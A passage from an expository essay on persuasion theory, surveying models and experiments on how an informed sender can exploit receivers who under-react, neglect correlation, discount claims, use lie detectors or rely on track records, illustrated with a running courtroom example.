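That limit depends on the judge having a threshold. Azrieli and Das also consider a receiver whose action is her belief, such as an investor who invests in proportion to how likely she thinks a product is to work. The founder wants as much money as possible. The prior is 0.5 and the investor has λ = 0.5.

Against a Bayesian the founder can do nothing. Her beliefs average to 0.5 whatever he shows her, so his average payoff is 0.5. The same is true of one message to a conservative investor, whose beliefs also average to the prior. With two messages he gets ahead:

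- He first reveals whether the product works. If it doesn't, she drops to 0.25 and he stops. If it does, she rises to 0.75 and he shows her the proof again, which takes her to 0.875. The average is 0.5625.
- If he keeps repeating the good news, her belief in the good case approaches 1 and the average approaches 0.625.
- He does better still by starting with a blunt message, one that always appears if the product works and about 41.5% of the time if it doesn't. If the message fails to appear, he stops. If it does appear, he reveals the truth and repeats it only when it is good. A dud that passed the blunt test leaves her at 0.30 instead of 0.25, and the average approaches about 0.635.

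The last strategy is the best one Azrieli and Das report, though they don't claim it is optimal. They show that he can never get above 0.75, because her average belief cannot exceed 0.5 when the product doesn't work.

Under-reaction makes the investor here easier to exploit than a Bayesian, because a Bayesian learns nothing from seeing the same proof again. Everything the founder tells her is true, but he corrects her under-reaction only when it suits him, so she ends up too optimistic on average. Her individual beliefs are still closer to the truth than the prior was, so she is better off than she would be without him. She would do better still with a founder who repeated bad news as reliably as good news.

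### Who is open to staging

The proofs don't rely on the linear formula. Azrieli and Das assume throughout that the receiver never completely rules anything out, and that she converges to a belief if the sender keeps presenting evidence that warrants it. For some results, it is enough that repeated conclusive proof eventually convinces her. Each result also adds a condition on the bias.

When the receiver has two actions and the sender always wants the same one, as in the courtroom, the sender gains from staging in every such problem if and only if the receiver's updating rule is weakly Bayes plausible. This means that no investigation can shift her belief in the same direction whatever it finds. If one could, there would be a courtroom case in which a single investigation wins every conviction, and more rounds could add nothing.

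If the sender wants the receiver's belief to be as high as possible, it is enough for the bias to be "balanced", meaning that the receiver's errors after the different possible results are not all in the same direction. Conservative updating is balanced because her belief is too high after bad news and too low after good news. This would still be true if λ varied from one message to the next.

Balance is also enough when the sender wants the receiver's estimate to miss the truth by a fixed amount, like an analyst who wants every forecast to come out a little high. If the receiver is a conservative updater, the sender's best single message is the full truth. With more than one message, he can always reveal the truth and repeat it only when the true value is the highest possible, where her estimate falls furthest short. The repetition also brings her estimate closer to the truth, so both gain.

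Other receivers who under-react are immune. Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* traces this immunity to a property called divisibility, which the economist Martin Cripps defined in 2018. An updating rule is divisible if the receiver ends up with the same belief whether she processes two pieces of evidence separately or together. A receiver with a divisible rule can be far from Bayesian, but she behaves as if she converted her belief to a private scale, applied Bayes' rule there, and converted the result back.

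Grether's rule gives a simple case. Write it in odds:

final odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

Here α is the weight on the prior and is unrelated to λ. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, this is the judge from the previous section who treats nine-to-one evidence as three to one. The prosecutor gains nothing by splitting that evidence into two three-to-one reports, because each counts as about 1.73 to one and together they make three to one. He also can't reopen a case after proof of innocence, because that proof takes this judge's belief in guilt to 0. Both tactics can work on the linear judge with λ = 0.5.

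Kobayashi proves that, for well-behaved updating rules, staging makes no difference in any persuasion problem if and only if the rule is divisible. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) independently reached a similar equivalence. If the sender cares only about what the receiver does, a somewhat weaker condition is enough to make staging irrelevant, but linear under-reaction fails even that condition. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, some sender strictly prefers to stage his evidence.

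Under Grether's rule with a courtroom prior below one half, everything turns on α:

- If α is below 1, the judge neglects base rates, and two steps are strictly better for the prosecutor than one.
- If α is 1 or more, the option of a second step makes no difference to him.

The value of β doesn't matter. An early draft of Kobayashi's paper held that staging hurts the prosecutor when α is above 1. The current version finds no difference, because he can put all his evidence into the first message. Staging would hurt him only if he sent an uninformative first message, because a judge who overweights her prior moves further from conviction every time she updates, even when she learns nothing new.

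Base-rate neglect has a large effect in the opposite direction. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, a judge whose prior odds of guilt are one to three treats them as one to 1.73 when she updates. The prosecutor can then get convictions against 68% of defendants with one message. If he first sends a message with no information in it, she discounts her prior twice, and the conviction rate rises to 82%. Each additional empty message makes her discount the prior again, so the rate approaches 100% as he sends more of them.

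### How the judge handles a growing file

All of the gains against the linear judge depend on the assumption that after each report she updates from her last belief and stays partly anchored to it. Azrieli and Das think this best captures biased updating as information arrives, but they discuss two alternatives, and the courtroom numbers are very different under each.

In the first, the judge reads the whole file and works out the correct posterior before she under-reacts, moving only a share λ of the way from her original prior to that posterior. Staging the evidence no longer helps the prosecutor. If the file contains proof of innocence, the correct posterior is 0 whatever he adds later, so at λ = 0.5 her belief is 0.125 and she acquits. At that λ, he is back to convicting one third of defendants.

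A moderately conservative judge can restore the protection that repeated messages had worn away by waiting and judging once. Waiting does not help a very unresponsive judge. At λ = 0.3, a judge who waits can never convict, and her accuracy returns to 75%, whereas a persistent prosecutor would have raised it to 94%.

In the second alternative, the judge updates after each report, using her last belief as the prior in Bayes' rule, but then drifts back towards her starting belief of 0.25 rather than towards her last belief. Azrieli and Das note that this can make staging harder, because evidence from repeated reports no longer accumulates. This is true for a judge with λ = 0.3, whose belief can never rise above 0.475. But staging works very well against a judge with λ = 0.5. Each clearing report leaves her at 0.125, however many came before, and at that belief she will convict on an incriminating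 result from a test that incriminates one innocent person in 21. If the test clears the defendant, she is at 0.125 again and the prosecutor orders another. After 50 follow-ups he has convicted more than 90% of innocent defendants, and he can keep ordering more.

So the same λ of 0.5 can limit the prosecutor to 33%, to between 41% and 50%, or not at all, depending on which procedure people follow. Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Sarnoff (2025) in which, for a large fraction of participants, the next belief depended on more than the previous one. This is evidence that Azrieli and Das's main procedure doesn't describe everyone, but it doesn't show which alternative those participants follow.

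### Copies that pass for independent evidence

A judge who waits for the full file must also be able to combine its reports correctly, and she can't if she treats coordinated reports as independent. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who makes only this error and updates on any single report by Bayes' rule.

In the courtroom the prosecutor just needs copies. He runs one investigation and has m witnesses repeat the result. She multiplies the strength of the reports together, so each can be much weaker, and he can incriminate a share (p/(1 − p))^(1/m) of innocent defendants:

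| Copies of the report | Innocent defendants convicted | All defendants convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 58% | 68% | 57% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 33% |

As m grows, he convicts everybody. The order of the reports doesn't matter, and he could send them all at once.

Even with copies of a report, there is a limit to how often a sender can fool the receiver if he wants her to be wrong in both directions. Levy and colleagues imagine an "evil" sender facing a receiver with a prior of 0.5. He wants her belief in a claim to be at least 2/3 when it is false and at most 1/3 when it is true. He can fool her a third of the time with one report. Copies cannot raise that above half, because any report that favours the claim has to appear more often when the claim is true.

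He gets around this by making the reports disagree. Suppose he has three sources, each right two thirds of the time. When the claim is true, half the time he has all three support it, and half the time he has two deny it and one support it. When it is false, he does the reverse. Each source is still right two thirds of the time. But a receiver who sees two denials and one confirmation counts them as one net denial and lowers her probability that the claim is true to 1/3. She is fooled half the time with three sources and two thirds of the time with ten weaker ones, and the rate approaches 100% as the number of sources grows. If she had understood how he coordinated the reports, she could have worked out the truth every time, since two denials and one confirmation appear together only when the claim is true.

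Levy and colleagues prove that this works for any number of possible states and any beliefs the sender wants to induce in each. They present it as a worst case, in which the sender can commit to his design and use as many sources as he likes, and the receiver sees no correlation between them. By contrast, Azrieli and Das show that a sender facing a plain conservative updater typically falls short of his ideal outcome, however many messages he sends.

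Conservatism does little to help a receiver who also counts copies of a report as independent evidence. Take a judge with λ = 0.5 who sensibly waits for the whole file but makes this mistake. She needs nine-to-one evidence to convict, and she treats two copies of a three-to-one report as nine-to-one. With two witnesses telling the same story, the prosecutor convicts 50% of defendants and she is right 75% of the time, so he regains everything he would gain against a Bayesian judge and she loses her whole benefit. With ten such witnesses, he convicts 85%.

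### Weak signals look stronger than they are

If people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, a sender has another reason to split strong evidence into weaker pieces. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, find this pattern in abstract and naturalistic experiments and in betting and financial markets.

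In the main experiment, a computer picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability. The 500 participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw a card from the chosen deck, and said how likely each deck was to be the chosen one. The researchers varied how much the card revealed. When the card justified a belief of 67% or more in one deck, participants under-reacted, as in the older studies. When it justified less than 60%, they over-reacted, and they treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. The switch came at about 64%. Earlier experiments had rarely tested evidence that justified less than 60%, which partly explains why under-reaction seemed to be the rule.

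The markets showed the same thing with real money at stake. Using more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily option prices, Augenblick and colleagues found that prices moved too much while the outcome was far off and news was weak, and too little in relation to the news as it came close. (It takes an indirect test to see this, since nobody knows the true strength of each piece of market news.)

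They summarise the experiment in a formula. If S is the logarithm of the evidence's true strength, people react as though it were 0.88 × S^0.76. If the judge applied this formula to each report separately and added up the results in full, the prosecutor would convict about 45% of defendants with one report, fewer than with a Bayesian judge. With two equal reports he would convict 51%, and with ten, 64%, at which point the judge would do better to ignore him. These figures extrapolate from decks of cards to a courtroom, but they show how easily the under-reaction that protects the judge from one strong report can turn into over-reaction when the prosecutor delivers the same case in small pieces.

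The assumption that the receiver adds the pieces up in full is doubtful. In another part of the experiment, participants saw three cards at once and under-reacted to the number of cards. Such under-reaction would reduce what a sender gains from splitting evidence, but how much depends on how he spaces the pieces and whether the receiver sees them as separate. When participants could buy cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones, so they might seek out the kind of evidence that misleads them most.

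People who scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking inflated weak signals more and discounted strong ones more, and experience with the task reduced both errors. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) builds a related model in which limited attention and processing capacity produce over-reaction when the environment is complex. A sender may be able to choose how complicated the file is, as well as how many pieces it comes in. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, a computer with no stake in what anyone believed drew the cards, so the results show how much weak evidence could help a sender but not how well a person or a machine would exploit it.

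## Skepticism about the source: discounting, lie detection and track records

So far the judge has doubted how much a report proves, but not whether the prosecutor reported it honestly. Ordinary suspicion is mostly about honesty. People discount a salesman's claims, watch for signs that he is lying, and wait to see how his earlier advice turns out before they trust him with anything important. An informed sender can adapt to all of these habits, but much more successfully to some than to others.

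### Discounting expected exaggeration

Suppose an analyst knows how fast a company's profits will grow and wants investors to believe a figure 5 percentage points higher. A wary investor subtracts 5 points from every forecast, which corrects the exaggeration as long as the analyst adds only 5. Once he knows her habit, he adds 10. If true growth is 4%, he forecasts 14%, and she subtracts 5 and acts on 9%, the figure he wanted her to believe.

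A proportional discount works no better. An investor who starts out expecting 2% and moves halfway to any forecast will also land on 9% if the analyst forecasts 16%. She is applying the conservative judge's formula, with λ = 0.5, to a claim instead of to evidence. The prosecutor could make his honest reports stronger only by making them rarer, but the analyst can raise his forecast without any such tradeoff, so a fixed discount stops protecting the investor as soon as he knows what it is.

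A more sophisticated investor would work out how much this particular analyst exaggerates and subtract that. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies what happens then. In the standard theory of cheap talk, words have no fixed meaning, listeners allow for the sender's motives, and he deceives nobody on average. The paper gives messages a literal meaning and assumes either that lying hurts the sender, through the effort or expense of fabrication, legal penalties or conscience, or that some listeners believe whatever he tells them.

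When the penalty for lying rises faster as the lie gets larger, the sender exaggerates until the added penalty for going further would equal the most he could gain from it. Suppose the analyst's loss is the square of the gap between what the investor believes and what he wants her to believe, plus half the square of the size of his lie. He then adds 10 points to every forecast. The investor knows this, so she subtracts 10 and recovers the exact truth. The analyst gains nothing by exaggerating, but he can't stop, because if he honestly forecast 4%, she would take it to mean −6%.

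Credulous listeners change who pays. Suppose half of investors take forecasts literally, the other half decode them, and the analyst cares about the market's average belief. He again forecasts 14% when the truth is 4%. The credulous half believe 14%, the sophisticated half believe 4%, and the average is 9%. Kartik and colleagues prove that the analyst gets his ideal average whatever the truth is, even though he never fools the sophisticated investors. Their skepticism protects them completely and doesn't cost him anything, since he makes up the difference by deceiving the others more. If only one investor in ten were credulous, he would have to add 50 points. (At some point even a credulous investor would presumably balk, which the model leaves out.)

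When the persuader faces a single investor who might be of either type, he can't average out his errors, because she ends up believing either less than he wants or much more. In this example, if she is less than 50% likely to be credulous, he would do better if he could commit to telling the truth.

All of this also requires a scale with no upper limit, such as the numbers an analyst can give. Five-star reviews have a top, and Kartik and colleagues note that on such scales the sender can fully reveal the truth only up to some point below it. The courtroom is an extreme case, because "guilty" is the strongest thing the prosecutor can say, so without commitment the judge learns nothing from his word.

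Some credulity in the audience can even help everyone else learn. In *Naive audience and communication bias*, Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) study a related model with partly aligned interests. They find that naive listeners lead to inflated language and biased actions, but also to more precise information than a fully strategic audience would get. Protecting the naive therefore means changing the sender's incentives. Kartik and colleagues suggest this as a reason to require "Chinese walls" between a bank's research and investment-banking arms. Sophisticated investors would understand the bank's forecasts either way.

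Real listeners seem to fall between the two types. In the best-known experiments on the subject, published by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, participants estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more. The estimators discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to compensate, so the disclosure left them worse off. A listener who knows how an adviser is biased knows which way to adjust, but she still has to guess how far, and the adviser can respond to the same disclosure. Disclosure doesn't always backfire, though. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

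Competition can also make senders exaggerate more than receivers expect. Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022), in *Trust me*, tested a communication game in which senders are psychologically averse to lying and deceiving. Adding a rival sender did not improve welfare, because competing senders lied a great deal and receivers failed to notice.

### Catching lies

Listeners who can tell when someone is lying don't have to guess how much to discount what they hear. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) examines how much that ability helps them when the sender knows about it. In courtroom terms, the prosecutor declares each defendant "guilty" or "innocent" and commits in advance to how often he will say each when it is true and when it is false. A detector flags each false statement with probability q and never flags a true one. The judge knows both q and the prosecutor's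 plan.

Without a detector, the prosecutor accuses all 25 guilty defendants out of 100 and 25 of the 75 innocent ones. Now suppose a detector exposes half of his false accusations (q = 0.5). If he carried on as before, the judge would convict 37.5% of defendants and be right 87.5% of the time. But an accusation that escaped the detector would be right two times in three, which is more certainty than the judge needs to convict. So he accuses 50 innocent defendants instead of 25, and the detector exposes 25 of these accusations. The judge again convicts 50 people, half of them guilty, and is right 75% of the time. The prosecutor now lies about two thirds of innocent defendants instead of one third, and everyone's payoff is the same as without the detector.

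He can keep compensating until he is accusing every innocent defendant, which happens at

q̄ = (t − p)/(t(1 − p))

This is two thirds in the running example, and only a detector better than that helps the judge. The table applies Min and Ederer's formulas to the courtroom.

| Lies the detector catches | Innocent defendants he accuses | Guilty defendants he accuses | Defendants convicted | Right verdicts |
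|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 44% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 67% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 67% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 97% | 58% | 42% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% | 29% | 34% | 91% |

In the last two rows, the prosecutor starts calling guilty defendants innocent, because the detector is now good enough that he can use it to prove his case. If it flags the statement "innocent", the judge knows the defendant is guilty and convicts. If it misses the lie, she still convicts, because he calls so few innocent defendants innocent that an unflagged "innocent" leaves her belief that the defendant is guilty at exactly 0.5, which is enough to convict. Even so, he can't fully make up for detection at this level, and every further improvement in the detector reduces his convictions and makes her verdicts more accurate.

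Up to q̄, then, the prosecutor neutralizes the detector in every sense. He regains his influence and his full Bayesian gain, and the judge loses her whole benefit. Catching half of all lies therefore does not help the judge in this courtroom, even though it sounds like a much better defence than giving evidence half the weight it deserves. A judge who discounts evidence that way (λ = 0.5) and has no detector is right 92% of the time against an informed prosecutor.

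The value of q̄ depends on the decision. If the judge convicted only at a probability of 0.9, a detector would have to catch more than 96% of lies before it helped her. If the prior were 0.45 and the threshold 0.5, catching more than 18% would be enough. Moderate skill at spotting lies is therefore more useful to someone who is already close to agreeing than to someone who is hard to convince.

False alarms don't help the judge either. If the detector catches half of all lies but also flags 10% of true statements, Min and Ederer's formulas give a conviction rate of 45%. The prosecutor loses a tenth of his convictions, but the judge is still right only 75% of the time.

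The prosecutor in this model doesn't mind being caught lying, and Min and Ederer acknowledge that senders who did mind would face a different trade-off. If detection led to fines, dismissal or embarrassment, he would have a reason to lie less.

### Ways around even a perfect detector

The table applies only when there are two possible facts and two possible statements. Min and Ederer prove that with three or more possible facts, lie detection has no effect on either side's payoff, however accurate it is.

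To illustrate, suppose that 10 of the 25 guilty defendants in the courtroom example are thieves, 15 are burglars, and the judge only has to decide whether to convict. The prosecutor calls the 10 thieves and 10 innocent people burglars, and he calls the 15 burglars and 15 innocent people thieves. He truthfully calls the other 50 innocent. Every accusation he makes is false, and a perfect lie detector flags all of them. But when the judge learns that a man accused of theft is not a thief, she knows only that he is equally likely to be a burglar or innocent, so she convicts. The prosecutor gets his 50% conviction rate, and the judge is right 75% of the time.

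Vagueness works just as well. If the prosecutor may say "this defendant is either guilty or innocent", he can say it about all the guilty defendants and 25 of the innocent ones, and call the rest innocent. He never lies, so there is no lie to detect. The judge knows how he uses the vague statement, and she convicts when she hears it.

Better detection can even make the judge worse off if the prosecutor has trouble committing to his plan. Suppose there is an even chance that he can privately drop his announced plan and say what he likes. A judge with no detector then ignores him, as explained in the first section. With a weak detector, she still isn't convinced by an accusation that it doesn't flag. The prosecutor's best option is to call guilty defendants innocent and hope the detector flags the lie, since a flag proves guilt. Each flag helps the judge, and her accuracy rises from 75% to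 83% as q rises towards one third.

When q reaches one third, an accusation that the detector doesn't flag becomes just credible enough for her to convict. The conviction rate jumps from about 8% to 50%, and her accuracy falls back to 75%, where it stays until q passes two thirds. The prosecutor persuades her using credibility that he couldn't have established without the detector.

Whether better detection leads to more lies also depends on how good the detector already is. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* (Yang, Yao and Zhou, 2025) models a sender who knows his own quality and a detector that misses some lies and flags some true claims. When the detector catches few lies, improving it makes a low-quality sender lie more, because a claim that gets past it becomes more persuasive. When the detector already catches many lies, improving it deters him from lying.

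### Checking the facts instead of the statement

The prosecutor can offset lie detection because he controls how often he lies. Min and Ederer also consider a judge who sometimes learns the truth regardless of what he says, which he can't control. If she learns it half the time, she is always right in those cases, and he persuades her exactly as before in the rest. The conviction rate is then 37.5%, and she is right 87.5% of the time. Any positive chance of learning the truth helps her, whereas catching half of his lies did not help her at all.

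She may not even need to carry out the check. Suppose she can establish the truth of any case, but considers doing so as bad as a 10% chance of a wrong verdict. She will investigate whenever she is less than 90% sure of the right verdict. The prosecutor doesn't want that, because an investigation would free the innocent people he hopes to convict. His best plan is to supply reports that make her 90% sure of guilt, which he can do in about 28% of cases. She convicts in those cases without checking, and 97% of all her verdicts are right.

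*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) analyses a more flexible version in which the receiver chooses how much to learn. In equilibrium she never learns anything for herself, because the sender can always provide whatever she would have found. With two possible states of the world and two actions, her ability to check makes her better off and the sender worse off.

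In richer settings, easier checking can hurt both the sender and the receiver. Matysková and Montes describe a sender who agrees with the receiver about the direction to take but thinks she goes too far, so he holds back information to keep her from an extreme action. As checking becomes easier, he has to leave her with less information so that she won't look for more, and she ends up worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025), in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, reach a similar result for a large audience whose members differ in how difficult they find checking. The sender must be truthful about anything verifiable, and he makes his public message less informative when checking becomes easier.

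### What people do when a detector might catch them

Samad and Rentschler's *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking* tested the prediction that senders compensate for lie detection by lying more. The sender committed to a rule for reporting the colour of a ball drawn at random from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. A detector flagged 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of lies, depending on the group. The receiver saw the rule, the message and any flag, then guessed the colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 if the guess was red. Each group had 60 students and played 20 paid rounds.

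Here the prior is one third, so q̄ is 50%. In theory, senders should lie about a blue ball half the time with no detector, two thirds of the time when it catches 25% of lies, and always when it catches 50%. Receivers should gain only in the group with 75% detection. But Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in lying as detection improved, so the detector helped receivers. Receivers behaved roughly as Bayesians would, and became more likely to guess a colour as its probability rose.

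Samad and Rentschler think the senders may have disliked lying, been less sophisticated than the theory assumes, or not expected receivers to be Bayesian. The receivers were better off because these particular senders behaved like the prosecutor who carries on as before. A sender who worked out the best strategy and was willing to lie could take that benefit away.

A second experiment found the same lack of adjustment in a different game, along with one sign of the predicted response. In Samad and Rentschler's *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), a sender paid for the accuracy of a message, and the receiver saw how accurate it was before deciding whether to endorse it. In one treatment, a fact-checker deleted a quarter of false messages before they reached the receiver. If receivers insisted on 70% accuracy, a sender could then have chosen about 64% and still met that standard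 after fact-checking. Lone senders didn't lower their accuracy in this way, so fact-checking improved the news that receivers saw. But when two senders competed, fact-checking did reduce their investment in accuracy.

Competition alone raised accuracy substantially in this experiment, the opposite of what one would expect from Agranov and colleagues. A likely reason is that receivers could see and reward each sender's accuracy, which they can't do when rivals only make claims.

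### A record of good advice

People who can't detect lies or check facts often rely on track records. If an adviser has been right many times, they trust him on more important matters. A hostile adviser who knows this has a reason to give good advice for a while. During the Second World War, German intelligence captured members of a Soviet spy network, the Red Orchestra, and kept its radios transmitting to Moscow. Some of the early messages were accurate, presumably so that Moscow would later believe an important false one.

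The classic model of such behaviour is in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). A receiver must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain, and can judge him only by his actions. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. According to the summary in *Honestly Dishonest*, a later paper on repeated persuasion, the wish to look like a friend can make even an enemy truthful. He stays truthful until he can gain more by using his reputation to deceive the receiver.

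A two-round example, much simpler than Sobel's model, shows when that is. In each round, an adviser makes a recommendation. The receiver gains the round's stake if she follows good advice, loses it if she follows bad advice, and gets nothing if she ignores him. She finds out afterwards whether the advice was good. The stake is 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. Of every 100 advisers, 60 are friends, who always advise her well, and 40 are enemies, whose payoffs are the opposite of hers.

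An impatient enemy betrays the receiver in the first round. He gains 1, but she never listens to him again and follows only friends in the second round. Her average payoff is 0.2 in the first round and 6 in the second, or 6.2 in total.

A patient enemy loses 1 by giving good advice in the first round and gains 10 by betraying the receiver in the second, for a total of 9. The receiver gains 1 for certain in the first round, but she learns nothing about the adviser, because friends and enemies have identical records. In the second round, 60 out of 100 advisers are still friends, so she follows the advice and gains 2 on average. Her total is 3, less than half of what she would get if enemies were impatient.

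In this example, the enemy gains by waiting if the second stake is more than twice the first. With n small rounds before the big one, he will wait only if the big stake is more than n + 1. She gains n from him before he betrays her, so she always loses more to an enemy who waits than she gained from him. With an adviser who had milder motives, such as one who lost nothing by giving good advice and wanted only one large commission at the end, she could come out ahead after enough good advice, although he would also have no reason to betray her early.

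A more skeptical receiver limits the enemy much more. Suppose only 40 advisers in 100 are friends. If every enemy waited, she would ignore all advice in the second round, so waiting would be pointless. In equilibrium, 20 of the 60 enemies betray her at once. Half of the 80 advisers with clean records are then friends and half are enemies, and she follows their second recommendation one time in five. An enemy now gains 1 on average instead of 9, and she gains 0.6, all of it in the first round.

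The enemy knows about the receiver's skepticism but hasn't neutralized it here, because he can earn her trust only by doing what a friend would do. The skepticism that protects her also makes her reject good advice from friends, four times out of five when the stakes are highest.

The receiver can do better if she controls the stakes and keeps each round's stake below double the previous one. An enemy whose payoff is the opposite of hers then does best to betray her in the first round, when she has least to lose, because any later gain would be too small to make up for what he loses by giving good advice first. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) describes a similar pattern in a model where the receiver privately knows how far her interests conflict with the sender's. If the conflict may be large, the stakes rise over time. But raising the stakes slowly exposes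 only an enemy who loses something by giving good advice. One who loses nothing will wait for the largest decision she ever entrusts to him, and she cannot predict from his record on small matters what he will do then.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a typical pattern in this literature, in which a sender builds trust early, then exploits it and loses it. They also study a variation in which everyone knows the sender is an adversary, but the receiver doesn't know how well informed he is. Here a record of apparent incompetence can lower the receiver's guard, as a record of honesty can. For example, a spy with a secret source leaves its information unused for a while to appear ignorant, and the target starts acting more openly.

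Suspicion can also distort the advice of well-meaning people. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), a social scientist who shares the policy maker's aims may still misreport her findings on affirmative action if the truth would make her look racist, because the policy maker would then discount her advice on everything else. A receiver who judges advisers by how their advice sounds may therefore lose information from people she should trust.

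A sender who expects many future interactions can also use his reputation in place of the commitment that the prosecutor needed. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, show that a sender who wants to be believed later can get the full benefit of commitment only if the best strategy he could commit to is "honest". *Marginal Reputation* (2024) finds that reputation can support a class of persuasion strategies if lying makes the sender slightly worse off. A patient sender may therefore do nearly as well as the prosecutor without being legally bound, but reputation is not always as effective as commitment.

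### Why a sender may want to give a skeptic more evidence

A skeptic may also think the claim is unlikely. If the sender honestly disagrees with her, he has good reason to expect evidence to help him. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that when two Bayesians start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer, on average, to his or her own starting belief.

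Suppose the sender gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and the receiver gives it 0.25. They agree to run a test that is right 90% of the time. A favourable result would raise the receiver's probability to 0.75, and an unfavourable one would lower it to about 0.04. She thinks a favourable result has a 30% chance, so she expects her probability to stay at 0.25 on average. The sender thinks it has a 70% chance, so he expects hers to rise to about 0.54 on average. If the test were right only 75% of the time, he would expect her to reach 0.35, and if it were infallible, 0.75. She likewise expects the test to move his probability toward hers.

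The prosecutor couldn't raise the judge's average belief because they started from the same prior. If a sender is more confident in the claim than his listener is, he thinks he can raise her average belief, so he wants to show her the most informative evidence available. If he privately thinks the claim is weaker than she does, he wants to keep evidence from her.

Good outside information discourages deception. Kartik, Lee and Suen consider a sender who can falsify his information at a cost, facing a receiver who will also learn something from elsewhere. If he makes her too optimistic, he expects the outside information to move her back towards the truth, and the better that information is, the less he gains by misleading her. He therefore falsifies less and reveals more, and both of them benefit. But when disclosing evidence is costly, each sender may leave it to the others, and the receiver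 can end up knowing less than if she had consulted fewer senders.

The theorem requires both people to agree on how reliable the evidence is, which they don't if the receiver distrusts the source. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the sender has rigged the test that is right 90% of the time, so that it always comes out in his favour. A favourable result now raises her belief only to 0.37, while an unfavourable one still lowers it to 0.04, since a rigged test would never have produced it. The sender knows the test is genuine, but he expects her belief to end up at only 0.27 on average. If she thinks the chance of rigging is 70%, he expects an average of 0.23, which is below where she started, so he would rather not run the test.

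A receiver's distrust of the source can therefore stop a sender from persuading her even when his evidence is good, and producing more tests that she suspects in the same way won't help. He would do better to have someone she trusts run the test. If she accepts that person's result as genuine, he can again expect 0.54.

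## How a sender learns a receiver's bias

The informed prosecutor has so far known the judge's λ exactly. But no one would tell him λ, and he can't observe her beliefs. He sees only whether she convicts, though if he faces her often enough, he can usually learn what he needs from her decisions.

A sender can learn a lot about a receiver's bias from one decision. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two coins in a bag, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. You draw a coin, flip it and get heads, so the probability that it is the fair one drops from 0.5 to about 0.36. You can now pay $1 to flip it again and win $1.40 if it lands heads. A Bayesian who cares only about the average payoff accepts, because the expected profit is 6 cents. Anyone with the same attitude to risk who declines must still put the probability of the fair coin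 at 0.46 or more. That person has moved at most a quarter of the way from 0.5 to 0.36, so λ is at most 0.25.

### Testing for a bias

Chen and colleagues turn this into a general test. To find out whether a receiver's λ is above or below some level, the sender picks evidence that would leave a receiver at exactly that level indifferent between two actions. The action the receiver chooses then shows whether her λ is above or below it.

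In the running example (p = 0.25, t = 0.5), a judge with λ = 0.5 is indifferent after a report worth 0.75. The prosecutor can therefore test whether a judge's λ is above or below 0.5 by running the investigation he would design for a judge at 0.5 and waiting for an incriminating report. If she convicts, her λ is at least 0.5, and if she acquits, it is at most 0.5. He learns nothing from a clearing report, since she would acquit whatever her λ. A third of reports are incriminating, so the test takes three cases on average.

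He can then halve the remaining range with another test. Seven tests of two to four cases each are enough to determine λ to within 0.01, if it is above one third. Below one third, no single report can make her convict, so he can't measure λ this way, and knowing it wouldn't help him if he sends only one report per case.

Some decisions reveal a receiver's bias faster than others. Suppose a manager starts with a belief of 0.5, approves a project if her belief reaches 0.7, rejects it if her belief falls to 0.3, and otherwise waits. To test whether her λ is above or below 0.5, the sender can use a test whose two possible reports would move an unbiased manager to 0.9 or 0.1. A manager with λ = 0.5 would move to exactly 0.7 or 0.3, where she is indifferent between acting and waiting. The sender can therefore tell which side of 0.5 her λ is on from her response to the first report, whichever report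 it is.

Chen and colleagues want to measure bias, for example to give biased people's opinions less weight when combining judgments. They don't count what the sender loses while testing, which matters to a prosecutor because every test is also a real case he might have won.

### Probing from the safe side

Pan and colleagues study a sender who must learn a receiver's bias while trying to persuade them. They measure the sender's regret, which is the total payoff he loses compared with a sender who knew λ from the start. Their example is the earlier case with a prior of 0.25, a threshold of 0.60 and λ = 0.70, where a prosecutor who knows λ can convict a third of defendants by using reports that would raise an unbiased receiver's belief to 0.75.

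The prosecutor loses far more by making his reports too weak than by making them too strong. If he uses reports worth 0.80, every one still wins a conviction, but they arrive 31.3% of the time instead of 33.3%, so he loses two convictions per 100 cases. If he uses reports worth 0.70, they arrive more often but never persuade her, and he loses all 33. Pan and colleagues compare him to a seller who doesn't know what a buyer will pay, and who loses only the difference if the price is slightly too low but the whole sale if it is slightly too high.

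If the prosecutor searches in the obvious way, by repeatedly halving the range as in the bias test, about half of his tests use evidence that is too weak. He repeats each test until an incriminating report arrives, which takes about three cases, so he loses about one conviction each time a test fails.

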